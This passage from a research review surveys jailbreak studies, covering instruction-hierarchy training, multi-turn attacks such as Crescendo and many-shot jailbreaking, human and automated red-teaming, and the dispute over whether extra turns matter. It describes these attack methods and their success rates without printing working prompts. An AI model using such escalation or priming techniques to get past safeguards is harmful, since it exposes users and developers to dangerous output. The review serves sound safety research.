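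The ranking may not explain this last gain. The researchers' example of a message that the model learned to refuse is a user assigning it the DAN role, so the training was not entirely free of jailbreaks. According to their appendix, they also put the test jailbreaks in the system prompt. The system prompt has the highest rank, so the ranking gives the model no reason to reject them. Training may have made the model more likely to refuse text that looks like an attack. That would also explain why it more often refused harmless requests inside prompts from Jailbreak Chat. It also did worse on innocent questions about its system prompt. Wallace and colleagues had designed both tests to expose such over-refusals and expected little effect on ordinary use.

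A ranking also gives attackers a reason to forge its labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that once a model has learned to give privileged text more influence, the software around it has to label every piece of text correctly, because the model will act on wrong labels too.

### Do models keep to the ranking?

Models did poorly in early tests of whether they put system prompts ahead of user instructions. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with harmless but incompatible instructions, such as a system prompt that required at least ten sentences and a user request for fewer than five. When given only one such instruction, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two conflicted, they followed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of responses, depending on the model. *IHEval* (2025) found that explaining to models which instructions take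 priority did not noticeably help.

Newer models do better. *IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin of HiddenLayer (2026), tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between the system prompt and the user. On average, models followed the system prompt's rule 84.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, DeepSeek V3.1 71.1% and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Geng and colleagues, because the conflicts and scoring differ, but they are enough higher to suggest real progress. In a subset of direct challenges, adding clauses that told the model to reject attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. Models followed a complete ban on using tools only 53.2% of the time. Each test used one user message, so the results don't show how models respond when a user builds up to a request gradually.

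The ranking also varies between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some were unaffected by which instruction was in the system prompt.

Persistent human attackers are a harder test. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) retrained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model kept revising its attacks to find ones that worked. OpenAI then paid 127 people, with bounties for success, to try to break the rules by adapting their attacks to the model's responses. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they averaged more attempts per task against the retrained model (52, compared with 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

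The retraining made the model slightly less pleasant to use. Its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training data included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and without them the model refused too much.

### When the user is entitled to ask

Most of these tests have a clear right answer because two sources give incompatible instructions. Guo and colleagues state the rule formally. Let B be the set of answers that the higher-ranked instructions allow, and C the set that satisfies the next-ranked source. If B and C overlap, the model should choose an answer from B ∩ C. Otherwise, it should ignore the lower-ranked source and choose from B.

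Suppose a developer sets up an assistant for novelists, and a user asks for a thriller scene in which a chemist explains her work to an accomplice. Many possible scenes would satisfy both the developer and the user, so under the rule the model should write one, but the rule doesn't specify how much real chemistry to include. The user has not impersonated anyone and is free to choose the characters. A model could therefore identify every speaker correctly, follow the ranking perfectly and still write out a usable recipe.

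Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. Edelman and colleagues likewise distinguish invented scenarios, which try to get around the instruction hierarchy, from impersonation, which exploits it. There is also weak evidence from testing. Anthropic's models did very well at respecting the hierarchy but less well against jailbreaks when OpenAI tested them in 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. But the difference between their jailbreak results and those of OpenAI's own models was within the margin of error.

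A developer can put a safety policy in the system prompt so that an unsafe user request conflicts with a higher-ranked rule. With such a policy, Guo and colleagues' retrained model gave unsafe responses in 0.7% of difficult conversations, compared with 6.6% for the original model, and remained about as helpful. But the model still has to judge whether a scene breaks the rule, and people may disagree about that. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training data because a simple program could not grade them objectively. OpenAI and others have also trained models to reason about the rules before answering, which at least addresses the content of the scene as well as the rank of the person requesting it.

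## Attacks spread over a conversation, 2024

Most of the attacks described so far, such as DAN prompts, fit into a single message. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft and Anthropic each published an attack that depends on what comes before the request. Microsoft's attack approaches its goal over several innocent-looking messages. Anthropic's fills a very long prompt with an invented conversation in which the assistant has already answered many harmful questions.

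### Gradual escalation

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described Crescendo, an attack developed at Microsoft, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The user starts with a general question on a related subject and moves towards the goal in small steps, building on what the model has just written. Each message can look harmless on its own because the user never has to state the goal. The researchers compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

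A developer who finds a DAN prompt online can train a model or a filter to recognize it, but Crescendo has no fixed text to recognize because the user writes each message in response to the model. When the researchers took messages that had worked on one model and sent them to another, many still worked, but for some tasks the success rate dropped almost to zero.

The researchers first carried out the attack by hand on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. They tried ten tasks on each model, with up to four attempts per task, and could usually edit and resend a message that the model refused. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 cases. That count includes two cases in which an output filter in Google's chat service caught the answer but the model produced it through the unfiltered API.

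The ten tasks varied in seriousness. They included a drug recipe and a white nationalist manifesto, but also a rant full of swearing and a story in which one man cuts another with a knife. Getting a model to write the knife story shows that it can be led to break a rule, but is little evidence that the model is dangerous.

The researchers then automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the messages and judge the answers. Each run lasted up to ten rounds, and the tool could withdraw and rephrase a refused message up to ten times. They ran the attack ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks and compared the results with those of other attacks, including PAIR, which has a model repeatedly rewrite a single prompt.

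| Attack | GPT-4, per run | GPT-4, per task | Gemini Pro, per run | Gemini Pro, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |

Crescendo's lead looks much smaller per task than per run, because a task counts as a success if any one of ten runs succeeds. The paper's abstract gives Crescendo's lead over its rivals on GPT-4 as 29–61%, which is the gap in success rates divided by Crescendo's own rate. The lead per run was 16 to 34 percentage points.

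The comparison was also somewhat uneven because Anthropic had not released the code or examples for many-shot jailbreaking, so Russinovich and colleagues had to rebuild it with examples from another dataset. The GPT-4 judge's output sometimes stated that an answer completed the task but did not rate it a success, because the answer broke safety rules. The researchers added a second judge to catch such cases and checked the highest-scoring answers themselves.

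On another 100 tasks, the automated attack succeeded against GPT-4 in 63.2% of runs, and at least once on 91 tasks. The researchers succeeded on the other nine by running the attack manually. Successful attacks usually took fewer than five turns. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 resisted the attack only about as well as the 7-billion-parameter version. Two defences that added safety reminders to every user message reduced the attack's success on some of the harder tasks but had little effect on others, such as political misinformation.

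Before submitting the paper, the researchers reported the attack to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, and one of these companies worked with them to improve its filters. They also suggested using their tool to generate training data. A fixed set of conversations would be less useful for this, because the later messages depend on how the model being attacked answers the earlier ones.

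### Hundreds of invented answers

Anthropic's attack became possible because models could accept much longer inputs. During 2023, the largest context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used this space for a fictitious dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the attacker's real question. Models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without retraining, an ability called in-context learning, and here they learn to answer harmful questions.

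This is a single-turn attack by the definitions used here, since the attacker sends everything at once and the model never wrote the earlier answers. The standard version also needs API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented history. It belongs with multi-turn priming because both rely on earlier text to influence later answers, and because researchers can control the number of examples exactly.

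The team tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. When the prompt requested harmful material, such as deceptive or violent content, the attack on Claude 2.0 always failed with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens. To compare models from different developers, the team used a milder test, yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and around 128 examples were enough to make every model adopt the undesirable answers.

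The examples did not have to be about the same subject as the final question, as long as they were varied. When the final question was about deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. So the model seemed to learn a general willingness to answer. An attacker could therefore write the examples without already having the dangerous information.

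### The power law

A success rate says little while an attack almost never works, because 0 successes out of 100 could hide a large change in the underlying probability. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the probability P that the model gave to a particular harmful answer. They converted it to a negative log-likelihood, −log P, which is zero if the model is certain to give that answer and gets larger as the answer becomes less likely. They averaged this over many questions and found that it followed the formula

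−E[log P] = C × n^(−α) + K

where E means the average, n is the number of examples, and C, α and K are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law, because n appears raised to a fixed power.

Suppose K is zero, C is 16 and α is 0.5 (numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy). With 4 examples the negative log-likelihood is 8, with 16 it is 4, with 64 it is 2, and with 256 it is 1, so it halves each time the number of examples quadruples. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.03%, 1.8%, 14% and 37%.

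On ordinary axes, these values form a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. On log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications (4 to 16 takes up as much space as 64 to 256), they form a straight line. Its slope, −α, shows how quickly additional examples help the attacker, and its height depends on C, which the researchers call the intercept. If the line continues, researchers can use short prompts to predict roughly how long a prompt would have to be for the attack to work.

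The formula describes the probability of particular answers and does not directly give an attack success rate. The researchers found the pattern in all three kinds of test they ran, including one that tried to make the model insult users who had asked innocent questions. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) also found a power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open model.

### Why fine-tuning only delayed the effect

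The Anthropic team used the power law to identify two ways a defence could help. It could raise the line (increase C), so that an attacker needs more examples to reach the same probability, or flatten it (reduce α), so that adding examples helps less. In the invented case, 256 examples brought the probability to 37%. Doubling C would raise the number needed to 1,024, and halving α would raise it to 65,536. If α fell to zero, no number of examples would be enough.

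Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly increased the number of examples an attack needed. The researchers then trained against the attack itself. They fine-tuned a model on harmless responses to attacks with up to ten examples and tested it on attacks with up to 30. They also included such attacks in reinforcement learning and penalized harmful answers. Both methods made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but each further example still helped the attack about as much as before.

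That might be enough for a model with a short context window. But context windows were growing, and combining the attack with other jailbreaks reduced the number of examples it needed, which could cancel out some of the gain from training. Limiting prompt length would work, but it would take away the long prompts that users want.

The slope is probably hard to change because the attack uses the same ability as ordinary in-context learning. The researchers found power laws on harmless tasks too, including trivia and common-sense questions. If the same mechanism is responsible for both, training it away could make the model worse at learning from legitimate examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes on many tasks, so models that learned better in context also seemed more vulnerable. The link between the attack and in-context learning is still a hypothesis, and the researchers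 did not rule out that a different kind of training could work.

Changing the prompt was more promising. With 205 examples of deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%, but putting warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The researchers had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary use. More training of the usual kind would probably not be enough to stop the attack, but their finding about fine-tuning does not rule out other defenses.

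### Scale AI's human testers

In both papers, researchers demonstrated their own attacks. In August 2024, the data company Scale AI published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), which reported a test by professional red-teamers, people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers gave them 240 harmful goals and four defended versions of Llama 3 8B to attack, and let them use any conversational methods they liked.

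Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, used circuit breakers, which train a model to represent harmful text differently, so that it produces nonsense or stops when it starts to write such text. LAT trained the model against disturbances to its internal activity. DeRTa trained the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, which addresses the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues had described.

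Each tester had up to 30 minutes per goal and could see only the chat. If the first tester got a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o also classified the answer as harmful. The researchers also ran six automated single-turn attacks, two of which used the model's internal workings. The table gives the share of goals achieved. For CYGNET, a closed model, the automated figures come from its developers.

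| Defence | Human testers | At least one of the automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The human testers did better than the automated attacks against every defence, beating all of them combined by 20 to 65 percentage points on the three open models. The paper's headline success rate of more than 70% applies to three of the four defences, since the testers failed on nearly half the goals against RR. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. CYGNET had resisted all the automated attacks in its developers' tests, but the human testers broke it more often than RR, so the automated results did not rank the two defences correctly.

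The test shows that a good score against automated single-turn attacks is weak evidence of safety against people. It does not show how much of the gap comes from having several turns, because the testers were also experienced, several of them could work on the same goal, and they could adjust how randomly the model picks its words. They used more than one turn in 92% of their successes, but they did not have to try the same goals in a single message. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison. In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether additional turns matter in themselves.

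The models were also small, with experimental defences and no separate filters, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial products, even those of 2024. The defences also seemed to make the models less useful. One tester reported that RR could produce gibberish when asked what doctors do, because the answer might mention disease. Another said all of the models were too safe to be worth using.

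A second experiment used a model that had undergone unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model not to share it. The testers spent 240 hours trying to recover answers to 43 questions about biology that could be used for weapons. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined, which shows that some of the knowledge was still in the model. But it was lower than their success rate against any of the other defences, possibly because they had no technical experience in biosecurity and found it hard to tell what to ask for.

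### Three proposed causes

One explanation for these failures is that a model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier answers. Russinovich and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 70B with a short conversation meant to make it swear. They estimated compliance from the probability that the answer would open with a word that usually led to agreement. After the same earlier turns, the estimate was 99.9% when the final request referred to the model's own text and below 1% when it said explicitly what the user wanted.

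They also supplied the model's previous answer one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose as the text got longer, and it still reached 100% when they removed the most influential sentence, so the effect came from the answer as a whole. But the experiment covers only one mild goal and doesn't separate two possible causes. A request that refers back to earlier text relies on the model's own words, and it also contains less wording that would trigger a refusal.

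The second explanation is that the user spreads the harmful intent over several messages. A filter that checks each message separately may find nothing wrong, and the model might also fail to detect the intent if its refusals depend mostly on the latest request.

The third concerns training. Li, Han and colleagues point out that developers often use short, single-turn conversations for refusal training. A long conversation would then be another case of what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization, because refusal training didn't cover that form of input.

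Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for evidence of these causes inside two models, Llama 3 8B and its RR version, which has circuit breakers. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 54.2% on the RR version. The developers of circuit breakers had reported that unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. This fits the third explanation well, because the defence that stopped most single-turn attacks made little difference to Crescendo.

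The researchers then trained classifiers on 4,800 single-turn exchanges to tell harmful from harmless text using the models' internal activity. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on similar text outside the training data. The researchers took the final, harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations, fed each one back to the models with different amounts of the preceding conversation, and measured how much of the answer the classifiers marked as harmful. Because the answer stayed the same, only the context could change the result.

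The classifiers generally marked less of the answer as harmful when the researchers included more of the conversation. The largest drop usually came when they went from the final exchange alone to the final two. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same material, the share marked as harmful rose again. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message keeps the model in a "benign" region of its internal representations, so the model doesn't refuse and the circuit breakers don't activate. By the last turn, the model has everything it needs to write the harmful answer but still represents that answer as harmless.

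This differs from the earlier finding that certain jailbreaks make a model less likely to refuse while it still represents the request as harmful. In a gradual conversation, the representation of harm may itself change. The two results are compatible because they concern different attacks and models.

The researchers ran two further tests on the role of the model's own answers. In the first, they pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, so that the model's previous answers no longer carried the assistant's label. The results were almost identical, and the attack generally still worked. If the attack relied on the models staying consistent with their own earlier answers, removing the label should have changed the results. The content of those answers seems to matter more than who wrote them, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that labels have little effect. In the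 second test, the researchers stopped the models from using the earlier answers at all. In some cases the classifiers then rated the final answer as more harmful, but in others little changed, which suggests that the attack depends mostly on the user's messages.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the classifiers were trained only on single-turn exchanges. As Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, the classifiers' results may partly reflect the unfamiliar form of a long conversation rather than what the model represents as harmful. Either way, the results show that a defence or classifier trained on single exchanges may not carry over to conversations. The study also covered only one kind of attack on two closely related small models.

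### Classifying attacks by intent

By 2026 researchers had published dozens of multi-turn attacks, many with overlapping methods and unrelated names. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 of them in *SoK*, a "systematization of knowledge" that covers work up to August 2026. They sorted the attacks by how the attacker organizes the harmful intent and how much a monitor would have to see to detect it, rather than by the wording of the prompts.

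| Type of attack | What the attacker does | What a monitor needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Uses earlier messages to change how the model interprets later ones | The whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | Keeps the same goal but plans or revises the approach to it | Usually the whole conversation |
| Trajectory branching | Explores several related conversations and uses what each one reveals | All the branches together |
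| Session splitting | Divides the goal between separate sessions and combines the answers | The linked sessions |

An attack can belong to more than one type. Crescendo counts as dialogue escalation, and also as strategy refinement because the attacker changes the next message after a refusal. Two reviewers classified the attacks separately and agreed on 40 of the 45. The review excludes many-shot jailbreaking because it uses a single prompt that contains invented dialogues.

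Li, Wulianghai and colleagues also tested whether these attacks work because of how they are organized or just because they are long. On four models, they compared a direct request, repeated rewordings of that request, and a conversation of similar length that moved gradually from safe topics to more sensitive ones. On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, the rewordings 18% and the escalating conversation 71%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 5%, 9% and 44%. Across the four models, rewording raised the success rate by at most six percentage points over the direct request, and escalation raised it by at least 39.

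This is good evidence that length alone does not explain the success of escalation. It is weaker evidence that the organization of the conversation matters, since repeating a refused request also fills the conversation with refusals, and a model may continue that pattern. A second experiment partly avoids this problem by varying the order of preparatory questions on seven models. A steady increase in severity did best on four of them, including Llama 3, where it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 48% for a random order and 46% for mild questions only. On the other three, one of the alternatives did just as well. The paper claims that a steady increase was strongest on all seven models, but these results show that its advantage depends on the model.

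The classification is most useful for showing what a defence could detect. A filter that checks one message at a time could judge every message correctly and still miss a dialogue-escalation attack, because the evidence is in the relation between messages. Checking the whole conversation would help detect escalation but not session splitting, where each session may contain only an innocent part of the goal. The experiments tested only attacks within a single conversation, because the researchers found no implementations of branching or splitting suitable for a controlled test. The claims about what a monitor needs to see to detect those two attacks therefore rest on analysis of how they work.

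## Automated attackers and the dispute over extra turns, 2025

Scale AI's testers spent about a quarter of an hour on each successful attack. *M2S* (2025) reported that expert-led conversations could reliably break strong defences but took a lot of labour, while automated single prompts took little effort but were less likely to work. Other researchers avoided this trade-off by having a model hold the conversation.

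An automated attack usually involves three models. Researchers give the attacker model a harmful goal and instructions for pursuing it. The attacker writes a message, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker then uses the answer, and in some versions the score, to write its next message. This continues until the judge scores an answer as a success or the conversation reaches a set length. The automated version of Crescendo already worked this way in 2024, with GPT-4 as both attacker and judge. Once someone has written the software and the attacker's instructions, the person running the attack doesn't need to know how to persuade a model and can run many conversations at once.

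### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in Nature Communications, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether reasoning models could jailbreak other models without elaborate software. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it replies, so an attacker can plan in text that the target doesn't see. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received one set of instructions and then talked to nine target models without supervision, for ten turns per conversation. The 70 goals covered seven areas, including cybercrime, poisons and weapons. Three judge models, two of which were also targets, scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

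The headline success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 goals. A goal counted as achieved if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-scoring answer, so the rate does not describe any one model. Among the individual targets, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer on 2.86% of the goals (two of the 70), o4-mini on 34.29%, GPT-4o on 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 on 90%.

The attackers' results varied almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 achieved 90% of the goals against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B achieved only 12.86%. Qwen3 often told the target which tactics it was about to use, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The researchers also tried DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as an attacker on a random subset of the goals. Only four of the 900 answers it obtained got the top score, and the researchers concluded that reasoning was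 essential. One non-reasoning model is weak evidence for that, and Qwen3's poor results show that reasoning was not enough by itself.

The attacks still depended on human skill. Attackers given only a brief order to jailbreak the target seemed unable to do it. The instructions that worked, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing, explained how to handle refusals and suggested kinds of persuasion. The attackers mostly kept to these suggestions. However, once one person has written such instructions, anybody can copy them, as people did with DAN prompts. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore did not publish theirs. They checked some of the harmful answers by hand but could not confirm that the answers were accurate.

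### The TEMPEST replication

Hagendorff and colleagues ran one conversation for each combination of goal, attacker and target. The TEMPEST attack runs several conversations at once, drops those whose answers score badly and changes its approach when the target refuses. Its developers had reported success rates of 97% to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran it against ten newer models in December 2025 for about $2,400 in total. The attack could keep up to six conversations going at once for each goal, each with up to five turns. The "1,000 harmful behaviors" in the paper's abstract are 100 behaviours from a public benchmark, each tried on all ten models.

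| Target | Goals achieved | Messages sent to the target for all 100 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 115 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 306 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 715 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2,409 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1,269 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3,318 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 8,038 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 7,974 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 4,260 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 2,804 |

The six weakest models failed on 96% to 100% of the goals, and the other four on 42% to 78%. Size did not explain the difference, since the smallest model and one of the largest both failed on every goal.

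The message counts suggest that the highest success rates are weaker evidence about multi-turn attacks than they appear. Mistral Large 3 received 115 messages for 100 goals, so nearly all the attacks on it must have worked with the opening message. Attacks on the six weakest models took between one and four turns on average. These models were easy to break, and the test gives little reason to think they would have resisted a good single prompt.

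DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and also judged whether they succeeded. Young checked its judgments on 500 conversations against a separate safety classifier, and the two agreed 78.8% of the time. DeepSeek labeled 74 answers harmful that the classifier labeled safe, and 32 safe that the classifier labeled harmful, so the success rates may be somewhat too high.

Kimi K2 failed on 97% of the goals and Kimi K2 Thinking on 42%, a gap too large to put down to chance. Young attributes it to extended reasoning, which may let a model work out what a request is for before answering. But the paper lists the two as separate models, so other differences in their training could explain part of the gap. Cogito 2.1, which the paper also lists as a reasoning model, failed on 96% of the goals. One pair of models is not enough evidence to settle whether reasoning makes models safer. Earlier studies that Young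 reviews reached conflicting conclusions, and some attacks exploit the visible reasoning.

### Training an attacker on its target

Some newer models resist ready-made attackers fairly well. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra against eight attacks that need no training. With one attempt per goal, none succeeded on more than 15% of the goals.

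The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker model (7 billion parameters) separately against each target. On 159 goals from a benchmark not used in training, the attackers succeeded on 53.5% against GPT-5.4, 66.0% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 38.4% against GPT-6 Astra. Under a stricter second judge, the rates were 34.0%, 28.3% and 18.9%. Even by the stricter measure, a model that looks safe against standard automated attacks may be much more vulnerable to an attacker trained against it. But training an attacker takes technical expertise and a great many conversations with the target, so chat access alone is not enough.

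### Extra turns as extra tries

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, a paper from August 2025, argues that much of the apparent advantage of multi-turn attacks comes from the extra tries a longer conversation gives the attacker.

If each try has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 5% chance per try, at least one of ten tries succeeds about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and at least one of twenty about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). An attack that succeeds in 40% of its ten-turn conversations could therefore be no better than sending a single prompt with a 5% success rate ten times.

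Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, showed how much extra tries can matter, using an old model, Llama 2 7B. Another team had reported that plain requests succeeded on 31% of 160 supposedly harmful goals with one try each, while the best of the 17 jailbreaks it tested reached 88% with about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, with highly random sampling, and got at least one answer judged successful on 83% of the goals. The two studies' judges were not identical, and some of the requests were not really harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), but most of the jailbreak's apparent lead could have come from the extra tries.

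Conversations give an attacker extra tries in several ways. An automated attacker may reword a message after a refusal or start again from the beginning. A test may also count a success on any turn, which gives a ten-turn conversation ten chances. In Feng and colleagues' tests on five models, GOAT, an attack that always uses all ten turns, succeeded 17.6% of the time on average if only the last answer counted, and 63.0% if any answer did. The success rate of Crescendo, which stops once its judge reports a success, rose only from 42.8% to 47.9%. Counting any turn is reasonable in one respect, because a later refusal does not undo a harmful answer. But the result then needs to be compared with that of a single-turn attack that also gets ten tries.

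The judge can add to the problem, because each extra answer gives it another chance to make a mistake. Feng and colleagues had the same judge, GPT-4o, rescore answers at which Crescendo had stopped. Only 82.8% reached the pass mark of 80 out of 100 the second time, and most of the rest scored 0.

The objection applies to both of the larger studies above. Hagendorff and colleagues collected 360 answers for each goal (36 pairings with ten turns each). If every answer had an independent 1% chance of a top score, 97.3% of the goals would have at least one, which is almost exactly their headline rate. As a control, they sent the goals directly to the targets, which at worst produced a top score on about 4% of the goals, but they did not make 360 direct requests per goal. Young compared TEMPEST with published results for single-turn attacks on other models. Neither study can therefore show how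 much the conversation itself contributed.

### Where the arithmetic fails

In practice, tries aren't independent and their chances of success vary, particularly because some goals are harder than others. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance per try on half the goals and no chance on the other half. The average chance per try is still 5%, but ten tries now succeed on 33% of the goals instead of 40%, and twenty succeed on 44% instead of 64%, with a limit of 50% however many tries are made.

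The attacker trained against GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect. By the stricter judge's count, it succeeded on 18.9% of the goals with one attempt. If each attempt had that same chance on every goal, ten attempts would have succeeded on about 88% of the goals, but the measured figure was 56.0%.

In an earlier paper, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for describing how probabilities are spread between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two parameters, α and β. When the number of tries N is large, the success rate is approximately

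1 − c × N^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. The last term is the share of goals on which the attack has not yet succeeded. This share follows a power law, like the one in many-shot jailbreaking. If all the goals were equally hard, it would instead shrink by the same proportion with every single try, which is much faster. A low α means that many goals are close to impossible for the attack, so more tries help slowly.

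This model predicted success rates after 1,000 tries from 100 tries per goal, with an average error of less than two percentage points. The researchers also found that an attack that works better than another with one try does not always work better with many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made small random changes to its prompt had a lower success rate than another attack at first, but a higher one by the 15th try.

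Turns in the same conversation also affect one another. A refusal stays in the context and may make the next refusal more likely, while a partial answer may make it less likely. The attacker can learn from both. Separate conversations come closer to being independent, although an attacker that relies on one plan will tend to fail in the same way each time. The formula can therefore show that repeated tries might explain a result, but testing whether they do requires running the single-turn attack with the same number of tries.

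### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair test would allow the single-turn attack as many messages as the multi-turn attack uses, including those in retries, restarts and abandoned branches. Both attacks would pursue the same goals against the same version of the target, with the same judge and the same rule about which answers count. They would also need equally good attackers, since a multi-turn attack might do better only because a stronger model ran it.

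In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied some of these controls to five multi-turn attacks on four models. They first ran each attack as its developers intended, with up to 50 exchanges. Then they limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the share of 159 goals achieved against GPT-5.

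| Attack | Original settings | Limited tries | Limited tries, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last place to second, mainly because the other attacks' success rates fell so much. Across the four targets, limiting tries lowered the success rates of Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker by 12 to 36 percentage points each, while Crescendo's changed by no more than five in either direction. Foot-in-the-Door hardly depended on extra tries, but most of its successes disappeared when the other judges had to agree. These results confirm that retries and lenient judges can produce much of a published success rate. They don't show whether several turns are better than one,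 because Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with each other.

Direct comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks give mixed results. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained attackers to make an AI agent misuse its tools. On the hardest tasks, an attacker limited to one message but given a larger token budget reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, compared with 77.4% for one that could send up to three messages. This suggests that extra turns add little once the single-turn attacker has had the same chance to learn, at least in conversations this short.

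Extra turns may also help only certain attacks. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that make payments, extra turns raised the success of attacks that used forged receipts from 1 in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183. Other families of attacks hardly changed. For example, false claims of authority went from 5 successes in 18,885 attempts to 13 in 17,666. An average over all the attacks would have hidden this difference. The researchers caution against generalizing from payments to other uses. The test also measured whether the agent carried out a payment, not whether a chatbot gave a harmful answer.

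By contrast, *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts for the same goals when each had one attempt, and that the gap grew with the number of turns. But the single prompts came from a different attack tool, so they may have been worse. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues provide stronger evidence that content matters. They compared escalation with repeated rewording in conversations of about the same length, and escalation did far better. But rewordings sent in fresh conversations might have worked better.

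### Replaying the end of a conversation

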